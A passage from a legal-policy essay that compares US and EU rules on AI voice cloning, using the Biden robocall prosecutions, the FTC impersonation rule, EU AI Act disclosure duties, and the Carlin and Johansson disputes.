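The FCC's reasoning leaves a gap for voice conversion. A swindler who uses it is speaking himself, so his voice may not be artificial in the FCC's sense. The ruling's wording about technology that makes a real person seem to be on the line could still cover him. The statute already covered recorded clones because it applies to any "prerecorded" voice, including a human mimic's.

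### What happened to the man behind the Biden calls

Several kinds of rule apply to the fake Biden call. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote a script urging New Hampshire voters to skip the primary and "save" their vote for November. He paid a magician $150 to record it in a clone of Biden's voice. On 21 January 2024, companies working for Kramer placed 9,581 calls, so the imitation cost about 1.6 cents per call. A professional impressionist would have charged more, but would also have had to record the message only once. The scheme was large because of the dialling equipment, which would have worked the same way with a human impression.

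Kramer's heaviest penalty, a $6 million fine in the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), was for calls that falsely displayed the number of a prominent Democrat's household, and it did not depend on the cloned voice. The order notes that the content of a call does not determine whether this violation occurred, but that a cloned voice can help show that the caller meant to defraud or harm people. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024), the FCC did not accuse Kramer or Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, of breaking the robocall restrictions themselves.

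New Hampshire's prosecutors used election laws, charging Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, each carrying up to a year in jail. On 13 June 2025 a jury acquitted him on all counts. Associated Press' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025) reports Kramer's argument that the suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll that the national party had not sanctioned. His lawyers said he had not impersonated a candidate, because the message didn't name Biden and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in that primary. Kramer also testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI. NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) adds that he had previously worked for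 the campaign of Dean Phillips, one of Biden's challengers.

Jurors do not explain their verdicts, but if they accepted the argument about candidates, the law failed for a reason unrelated to AI. A human mimic who recorded the same script would have had the same defence.

A civil case went the other way. Three voters sued with the League of Women Voters, a group that promotes voting. All three had realised that the caller was not Biden, and all three had voted. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge nevertheless recommended awarding each voter $7,500. This was $500 under the robocall law plus $2,000 under state laws on political calls, with the total tripled because Kramer had acted knowingly. According to the League, the court then entered judgment on all four claims and permanently barred him from making similar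 calls.

The voters could win without having been fooled because the rules they sued under covered the recording, the missing disclosures and the call's false origin. The criminal charges required prosecutors to connect the call with an election and a candidate as the statutes defined them. Rules about simple facts of a call are easier to enforce than rules about its effects. But the two cases are not directly comparable, because Kramer contested the criminal charges and ignored the civil suit. The judge in the civil suit therefore took the voters' allegations as true, and a civil claim also needs less proof.

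### A rule about posing as a business

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chose to name the harm. Since April 2024 its impersonation rule has forbidden people to pose, in trade, as a government body, a business, or one of their officers, if the pretence is likely to affect what someone does. The rule applies whether the impostor uses a letterhead, an accent or a cloned voice. Such deception was already unlawful, so the rule mainly changed the remedy. In 2021 the Supreme Court had taken away the FTC's usual way of recovering victims' money. Under the rule, the agency can again ask courts for refunds, and for penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

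The FTC's impersonation rule covers scammers who pose as a chief executive or a tax official, but not those who pose as someone's grandson. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals, citing the spread of AI, and the extension was still a proposal in 2025. The proposed wording doesn't mention AI. Cheap cloning was a reason to act because it made private people easier to impersonate, but the FTC didn't need to make AI part of the test.

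### Europe's duty to disclose

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act names the technology and requires only disclosure. Companies that provide AI generators must mark the output in a form that software can detect. People who use AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, they need only disclose this in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. This addresses Christopher Kohls's complaint that California's label would have covered his whole picture.

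The duty to disclose has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of generators that were on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act may require a firm to disclose that it dubbed a training film in an employee's cloned voice, even with his consent, but it places no duty on a firm that hires a human mimic to deceive customers. Disclosure also works mainly on people who already obey the law. A swindler will not label his call, so disclosure can reduce honest confusion but can do little about crime.

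### The four cases compared

| Rule | Impressionist on stage | Hired sound-alike in an advertisement | Cloned chief executive on the phone | Realistic AI parody online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELVIS Act | Arguably covered | Covered | Doubtful, because the call is private | Covered unless free speech protects it |
| NO FAKES Act (bill) | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not, because the call is private | Exempt if "bona fide" |
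| Robocall law | Not covered | Only if played in a phone call | Covered if software speaks to a home or mobile phone | Not covered |
| FTC rule | Not covered | Only if it falsely poses as a business | Covered | Not covered |
| EU Article 50 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, but a swindler will ignore it | Discreet label, if made professionally |

The cloned chief executive is the clearest wrong of the four cases, and ordinary fraud law covers it without any of these rules, as the New York indictment over false chief executives shows. The rules differ most on the sound-alike and the parody, where the complaint is about control of an identity and nobody may have lost money.

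A rule that names AI does not cover human sound-alikes, which matters more when a human could do the same damage. Advertisers who wanted a famous singer's voice used sound-alikes long before AI, so if a rule banned only AI clones, some would go back to hiring them. But human mimics could seldom imitate private people, so a rule limited to AI covers nearly all the harm to private people that a general rule would, without restricting impressionists.

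One could also argue that the law should deliberately treat human sound-alikes more leniently than voice clones. Federal copyright law lets singers imitate one another's recordings, and many performers learn and earn a living that way. An advertisement made with a clone needs no second singer and may use the original singer's recordings. Someone who accepts this argument has a principled reason to write "computer-generated" into the law. The argument is weaker if the audience believes the original singer took part, because her loss is then the same in both cases.

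### How rules grow old

Lawyers have argued since the early internet about whether statutes should name technologies. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), the judge Frank Easterbrook compared a special law of the internet to a course on the law of horses. Cases about selling horses, being kicked by them and racing them have little in common, and students would understand them better by studying the law of contracts and injuries. By the same reasoning, a "law of deepfakes" would group together fraud, humiliation, lost fees and parody, which have only the software in common.

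The law professor Paul Ohm argued in *The Argument against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010) that surveillance laws should name the technology. He considered it an advantage that such laws become outdated, because legislators then have to reconsider them. A neutral law can come to cover inventions its drafters never considered, without anyone voting on whether it should. Ohm was writing about limits on the police, but a broad law against imitating voices can similarly extend from advertisers to tribute acts.

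The robocall law restricts automatic dialling systems as well as artificial voices. It defines those systems as equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. By the 2010s many companies were dialling people from stored lists instead, and in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) the Supreme Court held that equipment that only dials from such lists falls outside the definition. Kramer also supplied a list of voters, so the restriction on dialling systems would probably not have covered his calls. The phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice" still covered them 33 years after Congress wrote it, because it describes what the listener hears and does not specify a machine. Drafters who want to name a technology can therefore name a lasting feature of it, such as the absence of a human speaker.

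"Computer-generated" falls between the two. It will cover new methods of synthesis, but its boundary is unclear because software already cleans, tunes and edits almost every recording. If a mimic uses an editing program to sound more like the star, the result is partly human and partly generated. Article 50 has the same problem. It exempts AI that only assists with standard editing, so the dispute becomes what counts as standard.

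Rules that name the harm also become outdated. Many depend on whether a reasonable person would take the imitation for real, so they face the problem Blitz raised for treating deepfakes as forgeries. Once people learn to distrust recordings, these rules offer less protection, just as fakes become more common.

Regulators can update a rule faster than legislators can, but their updates may not last. The FCC's ruling covers only "current" AI technologies, and in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) the Supreme Court held that federal trial judges do not have to follow the agency's reading of the robocall law. A company sued over an AI voice can therefore ask a judge to read "artificial" differently. That argument would probably fail, because a federal appeals court has also described the term as including voices that originate with AI.

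### Heavier penalties for using AI

Some members of Congress would keep the old offences and punish them more severely when the offender uses AI. In his statement on the FCC ruling, then-commissioner Geoffrey Starks mentioned a bill that would double the penalty for robocalls that use AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced in 2025, would raise the maximum penalties for mail, wire and bank fraud committed with AI.

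Increasing the penalty for an existing offence when the offender uses AI avoids some of the problems of creating a new one. The existing offence already defines the harm, and using AI is not itself a crime, so satirists are not criminalised for using it. The usual reason for the increase is deterrence. If cloning makes a fraud cheaper, a larger penalty could cancel the saving.

In the earlier phone scam example, automation cut the cost of each call from $10 to $0.30, a saving of $9.70. The robocall law already lets a recipient claim $500 per call. If callers had to pay that on one call in 50, the expected penalty would be $10 per call, more than the saving. Kramer's 9,581 calls could have produced claims of about $4.8 million at $500 each, or three times that for knowing violations. Because the penalty applies to each call, it grows with the scale of the scheme and needs no special increase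 for AI.

Penalties are hard to enforce. Only three of the recipients sued Kramer, and he told the Associated Press that he would not pay the FCC's $6 million fine. A larger fine has no effect if the government cannot collect it. Lingo Telecom, which has a business to protect, agreed to pay $1 million. The FCC could already impose heavy fines before voice cloning became cheap. When considering Kramer's case, the FCC (2024) noted that it had imposed a $5,134,000 fine over a robocall scheme that tried to discourage voting in 2020.

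A longer sentence for using AI would also give prosecutors something more to prove. A phone fraud may leave no recording, and an impostor could claim that he used only his own voice and the line was bad. AI detectors make too many mistakes to settle such a dispute alone. Prosecutors who could win without mentioning AI might leave it out, and then the longer sentence would rarely apply. American sentencing guidelines already add time for larger losses and more victims, the harms that easier imitation is supposed to increase.

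### Duties on the companies that sell the tools

A rule is hardest to write without naming the technology when it places a duty on a supplier, because human mimicry has no supplier. A duty to log customers or mark output has to name the product it covers.

The NO FAKES Act would cover a tool only if its maker designed it primarily to produce unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual", it has hardly any other commercial use, or its seller promotes it for that purpose. It would cover an app that offered everyone President Biden's voice, but not a general service that clones any sample a customer uploads. The bill expressly protects such general services from liability for what their customers make. The magician who made Kramer's recording used a general service, from ElevenLabs. The ELVIS Act has a similar test based on a tool's primary purpose or function.

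The FTC's 2024 proposal would have gone further by making it unlawful to provide goods or services while knowing, or having reason to know, that the customer would use them for impersonation covered by the rule. This would have applied to a seller of forged letterheads as well as to a cloning company, so a duty on suppliers can target the harm rather than the technology if it depends on what they know. But it is unclear what "reason to know" means for a company with millions of customers. Every cloning service knows that some of its customers will commit fraud, and if that were enough to violate the rule, none could operate.

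A more specific duty would give suppliers a clearer task, such as checking that the person whose voice a customer uploads has agreed to the cloning. This rule would be specific to AI but narrow. It would not restrict speakers or depend on what anyone said, and it would apply to companies that police can find. Like watermarking, it would not cover people who run free software on their own computers.

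### Carlin, Johansson and the problem of proof

The 2024 dispute over the George Carlin special shows what plaintiffs would have to prove under each kind of rule. The show's makers presented it as the work of an AI, but after Carlin's estate sued, a spokeswoman said that one of the hosts, Chad Kultgen, had written the whole script. Nobody doubted that the show imitated Carlin, but the dispute was over how much of it a machine had made.

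Whether an AI or a person wrote the jokes mattered for only one of the two main claims made by George Carlin's estate. The estate said the show's makers had infringed copyright by training an AI on decades of Carlin's routines, and that claim would have been much weaker if a person had written the jokes. Its other claim, that they had used Carlin's identity without permission, did not depend on who wrote them. Under the NO FAKES Act, it would matter whether an AI or a mimic produced the voice, but not who wrote the script. A defendant could advertise his show as AI to attract an audience, then tell the court that a mimic had performed it. The Carlin case settled, so no court had to determine what the AI had done.

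In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation. Many listeners thought one of its voices, Sky, sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI assistant in the film *Her*. Johansson said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked her to voice the system the previous September and she had refused. On the day of the demonstration Altman posted the single word "her". OpenAI withdrew Sky, but said it had been built from the natural voice of another professional actress, whom the company had hired before approaching Johansson.

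Everybody agreed that a computer had generated the speech of OpenAI's Sky voice, but they disagreed about whose voice it was. Researchers at Arizona State University compared Sky with the voices of about 600 actresses for the broadcaster NPR. They found that Scarlett Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky than 98 per cent of the others, but that Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's were often more similar than hers. Software that measures resemblance can't show that a company meant to copy someone.

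Under the rule in *Midler*, Johansson would have had to prove deliberate imitation, and Altman's request and his post would have been her best evidence. OpenAI's best defence would have been proof that it had cast the other actress independently. The NO FAKES Act has a defence for purely coincidental resemblance, but only when the person resembled is not publicly known or their voice has no commercial value, so OpenAI could not have used it against Johansson. She would still have had to prove that OpenAI knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that Sky was an unauthorised replica of her.

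A law that did not require intent would harm the other actress, who has a right to sell her own voice even if it resembles a star's. A rule that named the technology would not have protected her, since she had provided her voice for a machine.

### Which difference supports which rule

Scale, cost, realism and detectability change different things, so each supports a different kind of rule.

| Difference | What it changes | Rule it could justify | Main limit |
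|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | One imitation can reach thousands of people, mostly through automated dialling and posting | Technology-specific limits on automated distribution, whatever the message, with penalties that count each call | Misses a single large theft by phone, and does little against callers abroad |
| Cost | Private people become worth imitating, and offenders need no skill | A harm-based right that does not require fame, and consent checks by companies that sell cloning | Free software avoids the checks |
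| Realism | More listeners accept the imitation as the real person | A harm-based rule against passing off an imitation as genuine, with proof of intent | Covers human mimics equally, so it gives no reason to single out AI |
| Detectability | Victims and police may not know that a machine was used | Marking and record-keeping by suppliers, under rules that officials review regularly | Gives only weak support to a permanent extra penalty, because detection keeps changing |
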